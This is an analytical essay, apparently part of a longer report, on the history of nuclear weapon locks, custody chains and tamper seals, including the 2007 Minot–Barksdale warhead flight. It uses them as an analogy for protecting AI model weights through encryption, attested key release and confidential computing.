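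In the 1950s the United States doubted that it could stop a Soviet armored invasion of western Europe with conventional forces, so it relied on nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Command and Control* puts the number of American nuclear weapons held by NATO commands at about 7,000 by the early 1960s. Under American law only the President could authorize their use, but the physical controls were weak. Around 1960 an inspection team at bases in Germany and Turkey found aircraft ready to take off with fully operational bombs and foreign pilots in the cockpits. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When asked how he would stop a pilot who decided to leave, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a physicist on the team, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

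President Kennedy stopped sending weapons to the allies until there were plans to put locks on them, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. On May 29, 1962 his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, sent him a memo about the available hardware. Kennedy attached it to the order he signed on June 6, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). Wiesner listed four things a lock might achieve, each technically harder than the one before:

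1. stop a single psychotic individual;
2. meet the legal and political requirements for American control;
3. prevent unauthorized use by American or allied forces during a crisis or in combat;
4. make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it.

Wiesner thought existing measures had already achieved the first in part. The fourth would need weapons that destroyed themselves when someone tried to bypass the lock, which nobody had yet developed. The narrowest of his five options would have cost about $3 million and covered Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied alert aircraft. Kennedy chose the widest, at about $23 million, which put locks on the weapons of American as well as allied forces.

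People who have studied the order disagree about whom Kennedy was worried about. Bellovin argues in *The secret code is 00000000* (2004) that the threat was physical capture and had nothing to do with American launch officers. Ross Anderson writes in *Nuclear Command and Control* that the government told Congress the concern was untrustworthy foreigners, while Wiesner's list began with a crazed American officer. Wiesner ordered the list by difficulty, so coming first doesn't prove much. But he named American forces in his third aim, and Kennedy paid to lock their weapons, so Bellovin's claim seems too strong. Anderson also presents the order as a response to the Cuban missile crisis, which began four months after Kennedy signed it.

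Senior officers resisted permissive action links. They resented the suggestion that the military couldn't be trusted and feared that a lock might fail when they needed the weapon. Bellovin (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, adds that many of them disliked Kennedy and thought him too young and too liberal. They came to accept the locks because locked weapons could go closer to the front, even though Soviet troops might overrun them there.

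Installation was slow, even though the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) put the program ahead of nearly everything else. In 1974, during a confrontation between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, the Secretary of Defense learned that many tactical weapons still had no PAL. As late as 1981, about half the American weapons in Europe had mechanical locks.

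### How the lock works

Wiesner's stopgap for some bombs was a mechanical combination lock over the socket that took an arming plug. For other bombs and the longer-range missiles he proposed an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. Public accounts describe the later development roughly as follows:

| Type | Code length | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical lock | 3 digits, later 4 | Two people could each hold half of a four-digit code |
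| Category A | 4 digits (5 in some accounts) | For missiles; the crew plugged in a portable device to enter the code |
| Category B | Probably as in A | For bombs; a pilot could unlock it from the cockpit; later models limited wrong tries |
| Category C | 6 digits | Too many wrong tries disabled the bomb |
| Category D | 6 digits | Several codes for each lock, including codes for training and for disabling the weapon |
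| Category F | 12 digits | Like D, with a longer code |

A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities, so a thief who tried one every ten seconds would get through all of them in about 28 hours. If the weapon disabled itself after ten wrong tries (an illustrative number, since the actual limit is secret), the thief would have a one in 1,000 chance of guessing the code, or one in 100,000 if it had six digits. A longer code would also help, but the weapons laboratories found that people couldn't use passwords of more than 12 digits under battlefield conditions.

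A thief who can bypass the lock doesn't need the code. Engineers attached the earliest PALs to the weapon's circuitry, where a skilled person could have wired around them. A 1961 memo by Agnew describes a better arrangement. The operator would enter the code at an accessible connector, and a cable would carry it to a decoder deep inside the weapon. Until the decoder received the right code, it would interrupt circuits needed to arm the weapon. To reconnect those circuits by hand, a thief would have to take the bomb apart and put it back together. Designers also gave some switches misleading markings so that nobody without the manual would recognize them.

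From 1961 onward, scientists at the Livermore laboratory gave up on an indestructible lock and designed weapons that would stop working if anyone tampered with the lock. With category D and F links, too many wrong codes or an attempted bypass leaves the weapon inoperative until the factory rebuilds it. *Nuclear Command and Control* quotes an assessment that even someone with the weapon, its drawings and the skills of a national laboratory couldn't detonate it without the code. That standard has to hold for every weapon in a stolen shipment, because a government that stole several might be willing to ruin most of them to get one that worked.

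The Department of Defense describes two related devices, though some weapons have neither. An active protection system damages critical parts automatically when its sensors detect an intrusion. A command disablement system lets a person disable the warhead without an explosion, for example before abandoning it.

Much of what the public knows about PALs comes from Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who has never held a clearance and who labels his guesses as guesses. The code lengths, the lockout and the use of several codes are documented. In his slides *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004), Bellovin infers the rest from how the safety devices work. He supposes that early PALs used rotors, like the cipher machines of the Second World War, to block the high-voltage path to the detonators, and that newer ones use a microprocessor. Agnew's memo supports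 the general idea of an interrupted circuit, but places the interruption earlier in the arming process. Bellovin also considers a more elegant design, in which the code would decrypt the timing of the explosion, but he found no published evidence for it. He concludes that he still knows nothing definite about how PALs work.

### Strong links, weak links and the unique signal

Nuclear weapons contain other devices that look like locks but protect against accidents. A weapon can't detonate unless electricity reaches certain parts, so engineers put those parts behind a barrier that keeps out stray energy such as lightning. The openings in the barrier are switches called strong links. Each one closes the circuit only when it receives its own pattern of long and short electrical pulses, known as a unique signal. A modern weapon has two:

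- The intent strong link responds to a signal that a person must enter. The weapon can't store this signal.
- The trajectory strong link responds when sensors detect the expected flight, which for a ballistic missile means leaving the atmosphere and coming back into it.

A weak link is a part that the weapon needs in order to fire and that fails early under stress. One common type is a capacitor that melts at a fairly low temperature. In an aircraft fire, the capacitor should melt before the strong links and the barrier fail, leaving the weapon unable to fire.

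The Department of Defense allows at most one chance in a million of a nuclear detonation in a credible accident. Engineers could show that a single strong link would fail less than once in a thousand accidents, so they used two, because 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 is one in a million. As with two people guarding a vault, the multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, so designers give the two links different patterns and usually different activation mechanisms.

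The unique signal is easy to confuse with a PAL code. It typically has 24 bits, which allows about 16.8 million patterns, and the switch locks up after a single wrong bit. But Bellovin points out that the pattern is unclassified. That is acceptable because the signal is meant to protect against accidents such as fires. A thief could look up the pattern, so the weapon also needs a PAL. Developers of any security system can make a similar mistake by testing a control against random failures and then trusting it against an intelligent opponent.

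### Who holds the codes

The codes on the President's card prove that an order comes from the President. They are separate from the PAL codes and do not unlock any weapon. President Carter's card once went to the dry cleaner's in a suit, and FBI agents took President Reagan's along with his clothes after he was shot in 1981, but no one could have armed a bomb with either card. The PAL codes are distributed more widely, and air bases keep some in encrypted form. Bellovin suggests that a launch order could include the key to decrypt them.

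After Kennedy's order, officials wanted one universal unlock message that only the President or a lawful successor could give. They couldn't put the same code in every weapon, because a technician replacing a power supply might learn it and could then unlock all of them. They also needed a way to unlock some weapons without the others. By the 1970s American plans called for measured responses, so a President might want to release all the nuclear artillery in Germany and nothing else.

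Group codes solve part of this problem. Suppose every artillery shell in Germany accepts code A, and the shells of one brigade also accept code B. Headquarters can release all the shells by transmitting A, or only the brigade's by transmitting B, and neither code unlocks a bomb in Italy. Some locks also accept a training code, which gives a realistic response in an exercise but doesn't unlock the weapon. Other codes relock the weapon or change which codes it accepts. Units need to be able to change codes in the field because a crisis might end after headquarters has sent the codes out, when too many people know them.

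Headquarters must be able to derive a particular weapon's code from the universal code, but a technician who knows that weapon's code must not be able to work back to the universal one. Anderson writes in *Nuclear Command and Control* that American systems now meet this requirement with public-key cryptography, in which one of two paired keys can be published without revealing the other. As of 2004, Bellovin had found no sign of public-key cryptography in PALs, apart from a late-1980s prototype that the government never deployed. Both may be right, because Anderson wrote 16 years later and may mean the wider command system.

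The devices that store codes need almost as much protection as the bombs. Airborne command posts carried a control device that would blow itself up to destroy its codes. Tests showed that chip fragments a millimeter across could survive the blast, so engineers rewrote the software to store each key in two parts, more than a millimeter apart on the chip.

### The eight zeros

Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, claimed that for years the code for unlocking the missiles had been 00000000. The Pentagon denied this to Congress in January 2014, saying that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

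Blair (2015) replied by citing the Air Force's own manuals. According to a 1973 manual, under normal conditions the eight code wheels on the launch panel "will be set at 00000000". The launch checklist had no step for entering anything else, and Blair and his fellow officers left the wheels at zero when they practiced the procedure. The 1978 edition includes a step for inserting an unlock code. The declassified history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missile force, explains the change. In 1977 the command began removing the enabling code from the launch centers, and from then on the code would arrive only with an order to launch.

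Blair was right on the more important point, that the code was not a check on the crews before 1977. They already had everything they needed to enable their missiles, whatever its digits were. It is a little less certain that the code was all zeros. The 1973 manual also describes the panel as passing on a "secure code" when an officer turned a switch, so the number that reached the missile might have differed from the one on the wheels. If so, the Pentagon's sentence was literally true but still gave Congress the wrong impression.

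Strictly speaking, the Minuteman code was part of a use control system rather than a PAL. Bellovin distinguishes the two by location: a PAL is inside the warhead's tamper-resistant barrier, while a use control system governs the missile. The launch code would not have protected a warhead removed from its missile. The official definition of a PAL blurs this distinction because it includes devices that prevent launching. But Kennedy's order covered only NATO weapons, and the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) records that officials were still putting off a decision on Minuteman in August 1963. The zeros in the Minuteman code are therefore no evidence that the bombs in Europe had trivial codes.

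Accounts also differ on why the Air Force finally introduced real codes. Bellovin says Blair blew the whistle to Congress. Blair himself says the Air Force wanted to save money by employing fewer crews, so it had to let officers nap on duty and needed a technical control to make up for the sleeping officer. The official history supports Blair's account. The change was overdue, because the older safeguard of two keys set far apart was weak. Bellovin has read that launch officers commonly worked out how to turn both keys alone with a spoon and a piece of string.

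### Submarines and British bombs

The US Navy went without PALs on its submarine missiles for decades. A submarine at sea is hard to capture and has no foreign troops on board, so the original reasons for the lock hardly applied. A lock would also have been more likely to delay a launch, because a submerged submarine is hard to reach by radio. The slowest link, which uses extremely low frequencies, carries about one bit per minute, so a 12-digit code of about 40 bits would take about 40 minutes to arrive. Instead, the Navy relied on several keys and on procedures that involved most of the crew. By 1997 it had added a use control system, and the Department of Defense now states that submarine crews need an authorization code from outside to launch.

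In 2007 the British government revealed that its nuclear weapons had no PALs, and that crews had armed its air-dropped bombs by turning a key in a lock like those on bicycles, according to the UK Defence Journal. British submarines keep the arming material in safes controlled by the boat's officers, along with a letter from the Prime Minister about when to use it. If Britain's leaders are dead, the officers can read the letter and fire. A stolen British bomb was presumably much easier to use than an American one, so security depended entirely on guards and the crew's loyalty.

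The British government has said little about its current arrangements. In 1995, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the country's Trident missiles would have coded locks, and the minister declined to comment in detail (Hansard, 1995). The government gave much the same answer in July 2026 (UK Parliament, *Nuclear Weapons*, 2026).

The Soviet Union also preferred human controls to locks. It declined the PAL technology that the United States offered in 1971. Bellovin describes its alternative as three-party control by the military, the KGB and a political officer. This may have worked well enough against a rogue commander, but it would not have disabled a stolen weapon.

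### Always and never

All these choices are compromises between the two halves of the always/never rule. The compromise depends largely on where the codes are kept, not just on the lock. Wiesner reassured Kennedy that headquarters could, if necessary, give the combination to the American officer guarding the weapon. The weapon would then be as ready for use as it was without the lock, but the lock would no longer protect it from that officer.

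If only one headquarters holds the code, and an enemy has a 20 percent chance of destroying it before it can send the code, there is a 20 percent chance that the weapons won't work. With three headquarters, if their chances of destruction are independent, that chance falls to 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. But if each also has a 1 percent chance of leaking the code, the risk of a leak rises from 1 percent to about 3 percent. A commander who mainly fears a surprise attack will therefore want more copies of the code than one who mainly fears treason. Strategic Air Command mainly feared a surprise attack, and before 1977 every Minuteman launch center had the code.

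Crews of some aircraft can operate the PALs from the cockpit, but the B-1 bomber lacked this feature, apparently to save money. When B-1s stood on nuclear alert, the Air Force unlocked the PALs before takeoff. The PALs then gave no protection, and control depended on a separate code that the crew needed to release the weapons. A system that people unlock in advance needs a second control while it is unlocked.

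### What a use lock requires

A PAL works under three conditions, provided that the code is secret and kept away from the weapon.

**Nobody can remove the lock from the asset.** Early PALs did not meet this condition because a thief could wire around them. Later ones do because the lock is deep inside the weapon and trying to reach it ruins the weapon. The Minuteman launch code did not meet it either, because it locked the missile but left the warhead unprotected.

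An asset that is still valuable while locked needs guards as well as a lock. A thief who can't detonate a stolen bomb still has its plutonium, and might use it to build a cruder weapon or contaminate a city. For that reason, some weapons have mechanisms that spoil the plutonium core when someone tampers with them.

**A permissive action link limits the number of wrong tries.** A six-digit code is enough only because of this limit and because the thief has just one weapon to try codes on. If the thief could duplicate the locked weapon, each copy would allow a fresh set of tries. A thief can copy a file of encrypted model weights, so the encryption key must be long enough to withstand unlimited guessing.

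## Encrypted weights and controlled key release

The closest digital counterpart of a permissive action link is encryption. A developer can encrypt its weights and release the key only to approved chips running approved software. Someone who steals the file can't use it without the key, much as someone who seizes a locked bomb can't detonate it. The comparison is weaker once the model is running, because chips in ordinary use must decrypt the weights to compute with them.

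Encrypting stored weights is standard advice, and RAND's table of controls includes encryption in storage and in transit. Deciding which machines get the key is harder.

### From stored file to running model

Suppose a server in a rented data center restarts at 3 a.m. and has to load the model again:

1. The developer encrypted the weights long before the restart. Staff who run the storage can copy the file but can't read it.
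2. The developer keeps the key in a key service, a separate system with a list of approved hardware and software. NVIDIA, the dominant maker of AI chips, calls this a key broker service. A quorum of custodians can control the master key behind it.
3. The server has to prove what it is. As it starts, it records a digital fingerprint of its software, and the chip signs the record using a secret that the manufacturer built in. This signed report is an attestation.
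4. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with its list. If they match, it sends the key to a protected part of the machine.
5. The protected part decrypts the weights, and the model starts answering users. If the hardware works as designed, the machine's owner can't read that memory, even with full administrator rights.
6. The machine erases its secrets when the session ends. On NVIDIA's chips, the temporary keys disappear whenever the chip resets, as Nertney and Mandakolathur explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (2025). A stricter design would also erase them when sensors detect tampering.

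The industry calls this kind of protection confidential computing. No one has to approve each key release, because people made that decision when they added the software version to an approved list. Anyone who can edit that list can obtain the weights without direct access to the key, by approving a program that copies them out. The list therefore needs multi-party authorization as much as the key does. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one chipmaker's version of the technology, notes that attestation proves what code a machine loaded, "not that the code is correct".

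### How it compares with a PAL

A PAL protects a stolen weapon if the weapon is useless while locked and the thief can neither guess the code nor remove the lock. Encryption is better than a PAL at making the stolen asset useless and the code hard to guess, but much worse at staying in place.

If the developer destroys every copy of the key, every encrypted copy of the weights becomes useless, including any that a thief has already taken. A stolen bomb, by contrast, still contains plutonium that a thief could salvage. A developer that suspects a leak can re-encrypt its own files with a new key, much as military units change PAL codes, but the old key will still decrypt any stolen copy. The developer therefore has to protect or destroy old keys even after it stops using them.

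Guessing a long enough key is impractical, even with unlimited attempts. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a thief who tried a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10 trillion years to try them all.

Encryption stops protecting model weights once they are decrypted, so the developer can't lock a copy that someone takes in that state. A permissive action link (PAL), by contrast, stays inside the weapon after unlocking it, and some types can lock it again.

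Sources disagree about whether a model's weights stay encrypted in the memory of the GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models, while the model is running. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) says that NVIDIA's technology keeps them encrypted there. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) says that the chip controls who can read this memory but holds the weights unencrypted, because it needs them constantly and decrypting them each time would be too slow. *CloakLM* is probably right. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe encryption only on the paths into and out of the GPU, and Thiergart and colleagues also assume that data is unencrypted during computation.

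A server loads the weights when it starts and keeps them in memory for as long as it serves the model. A crew would unlock a nuclear weapon shortly before using it, but the weights on a busy server stay unlocked nearly all the time. While they are unlocked, their security depends on the chip's ability to keep others out of its memory.

### What the SL5 draft asks of chips

Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators (GPUs and other specialized AI chips) that protect weights even if an attacker controls the host computer, taps the connections between chips, or attacks the chip itself. They compare these requirements with NVIDIA's Blackwell generation and describe Ascend-CC, a research design, as one promising way to close some of the gaps.

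| Requirement | Blackwell | Ascend-CC |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in identity and attestation | Yes | Yes |
| Chip shuts the host out of its memory | Only with help from the host's processor | Yes, by itself |
| Encrypted links between chips | Yes, for up to eight GPUs | Not tested |
| Chip checks the code it runs | Firmware yes; other code depends on the host's processor | Yes, including the order of operations |
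| Protection against physical attack | "Basic" attacks only | Encrypts whatever enters or leaves the chip |

The main gap is that a Blackwell GPU depends on an Intel or AMD host processor with its own confidential computing features, so a flaw in that processor can expose weights on the GPU. NVIDIA also defends against only basic physical attacks, such as tapping the connection between the processor and the GPU. It excludes "sophisticated" ones, which an SL5 attacker would presumably use. Thiergart and colleagues' statement that commercial chipmakers exclude physical attacks from the threats they defend against is therefore slightly too strong.

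*Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) modifies the firmware of a Huawei AI chip so that the host computer cannot read the decrypted weights. The host copies the encrypted weights into the chip's memory and signals it to start. The chip cuts off the host's access to that memory, checks the list of operations it is about to perform, and only then decrypts the weights. It encrypts each answer before the host can read it, and it wipes the weights when the session ends.

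The chip checks operations because a hostile host could otherwise insert an instruction to copy part of the weights into an answer. It compares the programs and their order with a record that the host can't forge, and stops if anything differs. On language models with 7 to 13 billion weights, these protections together generally slowed the chip by less than 0.1 percent. But a model with a trillion weights is roughly a hundred times larger and would have to run on many chips.

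A fixed list of operations also suits a finished model better than research, where the code keeps changing. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether such checks are feasible for training, fine-tuning and interpretability work. They suggest instead merging many operations into a few larger programs and verifying beforehand that these can't leak data, alone or in combination. They also don't know whether chips that meet the requirements will arrive in time. Hardware security features take years to develop, so they want AI companies to approach chipmakers while a new generation is still being designed. They also want the companies to test a sample of the chips on delivery.

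### Newer chips and the cost of using them

NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, protects a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs as one unit, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*. VentureBeat calls it the first platform to do this at rack scale, and NVIDIA lists it as in full production. The size matters for the largest models because eight Blackwell GPUs, with 183 gigabytes of usable memory each, hold only about 1.5 terabytes, which is too little for a trillion weights at two bytes each. But the CPUs are still inside the trusted area, so Rubin probably doesn't meet the SL5 requirement that the accelerator defend itself.

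Outsiders also have trouble checking how good the protection is. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's confidential computing, calls the technology a major step forward but concludes that its proprietary components still hinder analysis. An AI developer therefore has to take part of the protection on trust, whereas the US government's own laboratories design and test its nuclear weapons.

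According to Jain and colleagues, most models were still served to users without confidential computing in mid-2026, because it slowed responses by 10 to 20 percent. Asad and Grunseid, who work for a confidential computing company, tested it on a server with eight Blackwell GPUs. Running a model lost about 1 to 3 percent of its speed if engineers had configured the software well, and 30 to 40 percent if they hadn't. Training lost 10 to 13 percent. They didn't test whether the protection works, but if their speed figures hold elsewhere, the slowdown is no longer a good reason to leave a finished model unprotected. It remains a fair objection for training, where 10 percent of a $100 million run is $10 million.

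### Physical attacks

In 2025, researchers published two practical attacks on the protected memory of current server processors. Both require someone to install a device inside the machine, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026), and a full fix needs new hardware. SC Media reported that one of them, TEE.fail, used cheap off-the-shelf electronics and that neither Intel nor AMD intended to issue mitigations. In August 2025, NVIDIA had named protection against leaks through such devices as one of its goals.

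TEE.fail could also reveal the secret keys that processors use to sign attestations, which is worse than losing the data on one machine. With a stolen attestation key, an attacker might make an unprotected machine pass for a protected one. The key service would then send the decryption key to that machine, and encryption would no longer protect the weights. The nuclear equivalent would be headquarters giving the unlock code to a caller with forged credentials.

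Guards help because an attacker must first reach a machine. *TEE Anchor* describes well-guarded data centers as more resistant for this reason, and proposes that the organization running a machine endorse it, to supplement the chip's own report. A developer could similarly set its key service to withhold keys from any machine outside the buildings the developer has inspected.

This only works if the developer trusts whoever runs the data center. *AMD SEV-SNP* describes a cloud customer who distrusts the cloud company as the operator of the software but has to trust it not to attack the hardware. That trust may be reasonable when the host is a large American cloud provider with a reputation to lose, but it is much less reasonable when the host is a government that wants the weights.

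### Who should hold the key

Developers increasingly have to answer this question because their models run in other people's buildings. NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal for this purpose on October 21, 2026, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). The developer itself operates and verifies the software on dedicated servers in someone else's data center. NVIDIA says that Dell and SpaceXAI use its technology to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises.

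The key could be in three places:

- **With the host.** The model restarts quickly and doesn't depend on a distant service. But the host can decrypt the file whenever it likes, so the encryption protects the weights only from outsiders.
- **With the developer.** The host can't open the file without passing attestation. But the developer can stop the model by withholding the key, which a government that relies on the model for defense may refuse to accept.
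- **Split between them.** Each can veto a release, so neither a corrupt employee of the developer nor a corrupt host can open the file alone. But either can also stop the model, by accident or in a dispute.

The United States stationed nuclear weapons on allied airfields but kept control of the codes that unlocked them. Similarly, a developer could let a host supply the building, power and chips while keeping the decryption key. This seems the best default for a commercial host.

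The NATO arrangement had two advantages that a developer lacks. The United States expected to release a code only in a war, whereas a key service releases keys every time a server restarts. American officers also guarded the weapons on the allied base, so the host faced guards as well as a lock. Confidential Bare Metal gives the developer control of the software but not of the building, so a developer that wanted to copy the NATO arrangement fully would have to post its own staff beside the servers.

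*Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a blog post by elsiejang1, considers this problem under American export policy, in which US cloud companies would run data centers in partner countries. Local employees or the partner's government might try to reach the weights. elsiejang1 argues that security depends on the least secure chip and data center in use. That is right, and it makes weights harder to protect than nuclear weapons. A developer can encrypt the copy in each country with a different key, much as each weapon can have its own code, but every copy contains the same model, so losing one unencrypted copy is as bad as losing them all.

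A standard format for release conditions would at least make it easier to apply the same rules everywhere. The company OPAQUE has proposed one, the Weight Custody Manifest, which ties weights to approved hardware. According to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026), the public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of attestations from real chips, so it provides little evidence of how the format would work in a data center.

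### When the key doesn't arrive

A key service that relies on attestation can reject legitimate hardware. NVIDIA repaired some of its older Hopper GPUs by permanently disabling faulty memory channels. The repair was harmless, but it changed the measurements that attestation checks, so genuine chips could fail with certain driver versions. Updating the driver fixed this, but until then a strict key service would have withheld the key needed to run the model on those chips. An operator with customers waiting will want to skip the check in such cases, and an attacker could exploit the same exception.

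Splitting the key makes outages more likely. If the developer's key service and the host's are each unavailable 0.1 percent of the time, a server that needs only one of them can't restart for about 9 hours a year. If it needs both and they fail independently, it can't restart for about 17.5 hours a year. Backup key services reduce the downtime but give thieves more places to steal from, as with launch codes held at several headquarters.

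Losing the key altogether is worse than an outage, because backups of the encrypted weights are useless without it. A running server might still have the weights in memory, but if the protection works, nobody can copy them out. The key therefore needs its own backups, protected as well as the weights are.

A server that has already loaded the weights can keep running without the key service, so a short outage stops only restarts and new servers. For the same reason, withholding the key from a host that turns hostile doesn't stop the copies it is already running. The developer could design the software to erase the weights unless the key service renewed its permission every hour. A hostile host that hadn't broken the protection would then lose the model within an hour, but every honest customer would also lose it if the service were down for more than an hour. A military base with an unreliable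 connection might reasonably prefer guards and procedures to a remote lock, as the US Navy long did for its submarines.

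## Custody transfers and tamper seals for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link protects a weapon after an unauthorized person has obtained it. Custody records and seals are meant to reveal earlier that a weapon is missing or that someone has opened it. A custody chain is the unbroken record of who held an item, where, and in what condition at each handover.

### One handover

Suppose a crew takes a nuclear weapon out of storage and passes it to a convoy crew, who will drive it to an aircraft. A complete handover has six steps:

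1. A commander approves the movement in advance, naming the weapon and its destination.
2. Both crews read the serial number on the weapon itself and compare it with the order.
3. Both crews check the seals and confirm that the weapon is in a safe condition.
4. The convoy crew signs a receipt for that serial number and becomes responsible for the weapon.
5. Guards escort the weapon to the aircraft, where the convoy crew goes through the same checks with whoever takes over.
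6. The officer who keeps the accounts records the weapon's new location and holder, so that the next inventory has something to compare with the weapons on hand.

The receipt gives the two crews opposing interests. The crew handing over the weapon wants a signature to end its responsibility for it, while the crew receiving it doesn't want to sign for a weapon that is damaged or missing. Each therefore has a reason to check the other.

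The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Manual 21-203* (2024) sets the accounting rules for nuclear weapons, including inventory reports twice a year, audits, and procedures for the Weapons Custody Transfer Document.

### Civilian and military custody

Congress didn't want the military alone to control American nuclear weapons, so in 1946 it gave them to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. The armed forces asked for custody in 1948, and President Truman refused. Early bombs had removable nuclear cores, so the commission could keep the cores while the military stored the rest. In 1951, during the Korean War, Truman released nine cores to the Air Force. Later presidents transferred many more weapons, partly because newer designs had the core sealed inside. By 1967 the military had custody of nearly all finished weapons.

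Today the Department of Defense has custody of a weapon for most of its life. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, builds and dismantles weapons and transports them to and from the military. Each department must secure whatever is in its custody.

Dividing custody gives two organizations a reason to compare their records, but it can also leave nobody in charge. *Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons and Mistaken Shipment of Classified Missile Components* (Spencer, Ludin and Nelson, 2012), an Air University study, describes such a division within the Air Force, where one command controlled the nuclear forces while another was responsible for storage, maintenance and custody. Most participants in the study considered this untenable.

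### What a seal can show

A tamper-indicating seal closes a container or panel so that opening it leaves a trace. Most seals are easy to cut, so they don't keep anyone out. The U.S. Air Force's *AFI 91-104* relies on the two-person concept to control tampering and on seals to detect it.

An intruder could cut a seal and put on a new one, so each seal needs an identity that is hard to copy. A serial number is the simplest, but a forger can print the same number on a fake. A random pattern is better because even the manufacturer would struggle to make it twice. The International Atomic Energy Agency has long used a metal cap seal with tiny marks on its inner surface. The agency records the marks before it issues the seal and checks them against the record after an inspector brings the seal back. Anyone who might open the container must not have access to that record, because they could change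 it to match a fake.

A seal reveals tampering only when someone inspects it. Minuteman crews inspect theirs at every crew change. If inspectors came only every 30 days, tampering would go unnoticed for 15 days on average, even with a perfect seal. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes a faster alternative from the American weapons laboratories, an optical fiber looped around stored warheads. The system can detect a change of less than a thousandth of a millimeter in the fiber's length, so it sets off an alarm as soon as anyone moves a warhead.

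Whoever finds a broken seal can't tell whether a thief or a clumsy technician broke it. The sensible response is to report it, keep two people at the container, and examine the contents before anyone uses them. This takes a lot of work, and if seals often break by accident, staff will probably stop taking broken seals seriously, as the guards at Y-12 did with their alarms.

An intact seal is also weaker evidence than it seems. Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory spent years testing seals, including types used to protect nuclear material. The team counted a seal as defeated if someone could get past it without the usual inspection revealing this, and it defeated nearly every design it tried, often within minutes and with cheap tools. A thief may not be able to practice on as many seals as laboratory testers can, and the team found that better-trained inspectors would catch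 many of the attacks. Still, the results are a good reason not to rely on a seal alone as evidence that a container has stayed closed.

### The flight from Minot to Barksdale

In the best-documented failure of nuclear custody, a 2007 flight carried six live warheads without anyone knowing they were aboard. The failure did not involve a forged seal or a broken lock. The Air Force was moving cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. Technicians at Minot were supposed to replace the nuclear warheads with dummy payloads before each flight. A B-52 bomber carried 12 missiles at a time, six on a pylon under each wing. Moving the missiles by air would take eight months instead of 24 by road, and would save $1.6 million.

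The mistake began when supervisors changed the schedule in mid-August, according to *Commander Directed Report of Investigation*, Major General Douglas Raaberg's official inquiry for the Air Force. They replaced one of the two pylons due to fly on August 30 with another that needed maintenance sooner. Technicians prepared the replacement, but nobody corrected the slides that a very junior airman made for the supervisors' meetings. The slides for the week of the flight listed the original pylon, whose six missiles still had their warheads. Supervisors rushed the last planning meeting because of a scheduled power outage, and one of them copied the wrong pylon number into his notes and then onto a whiteboard.

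On the morning of August 29, a team of five opened one storage shelter and took out the pylon carrying dummy payloads. That pylon had a paper sign on each side. At 8:49 they opened a second shelter, and at 9:12 they towed out the pylon carrying live warheads. Nobody asked why this pylon had no signs.

The two kinds of missile look the same from outside, so to tell them apart someone has to shine a flashlight through a small window and read the label. According to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), checking everything in a shelter should take about 45 minutes, roughly twice as long as this one was open. Witnesses disagreed about who was supposed to do the check. One new team member said he thought his job was only to open the doors.

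The supervisor of the maintenance bay nearly stopped the move. When a sergeant phoned to confirm which pylons were going, she told him that one of them had never been through her shop and wasn't ready. He checked a schedule, which didn't list the pylon, and called the team at the shelter, but the team's chief told him he had the wrong schedule. A second schedule and the whiteboard seemed to confirm this, so he let the move continue without calling her back as he had promised. Both repeated the original mistake, so neither was evidence against her warning. Raaberg had no doubt that she would have stopped the operation if the sergeant had told her what he had found.

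Five more chances to notice the warheads came and went:

| Who | What the person should have done | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tow driver | Confirm the payload before connecting the trailer | Connected it without confirmation |
| Munitions controller | Look up the pylon before allowing the move | Gave permission without looking |
| Aircraft crew chief | Verify the payloads before accepting the missiles | Signed for them without checking |
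| Loading crew | Check that each missile was in its safe setting | Did so, but had no duty to check the payload |
| Radar navigator | Check all 12 missiles | Looked at one, on the wing with the dummies |

The Defense Science Board lists a payload check among the crew chief's duties, but Spencer and colleagues say the technical orders didn't require one.

The base's tracking software correctly listed the pylon as carrying nuclear warheads, and still did so after the missiles had reached Louisiana, but nobody had trained the controllers to look up a pylon before a move. The navigator belonged to a Barksdale crew that had never touched a real cruise missile, and some members of the squadron thought a spot check was enough.

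The B-52 took off on August 30 and flew more than 1,400 miles. Nine hours after it landed, a handling crew at Barksdale followed its checklist, looked through the missiles' windows and found the warheads. For more than 36 hours, nobody had noticed that they were missing, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), the record of a hearing on the incident. The committee's chairman, Carl Levin, said each warhead was about ten times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

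The crew could not have armed or launched the missiles, though in an emergency they might have dropped them. At the hearing, Lieutenant General Daniel Darnell said that the weapons had been secure and always in the hands of American airmen. When Levin pressed him, Darnell admitted that the pilots hadn't known the weapons were on board. Physical possession was a weak safeguard, because people protect a plane according to what they think it is carrying.

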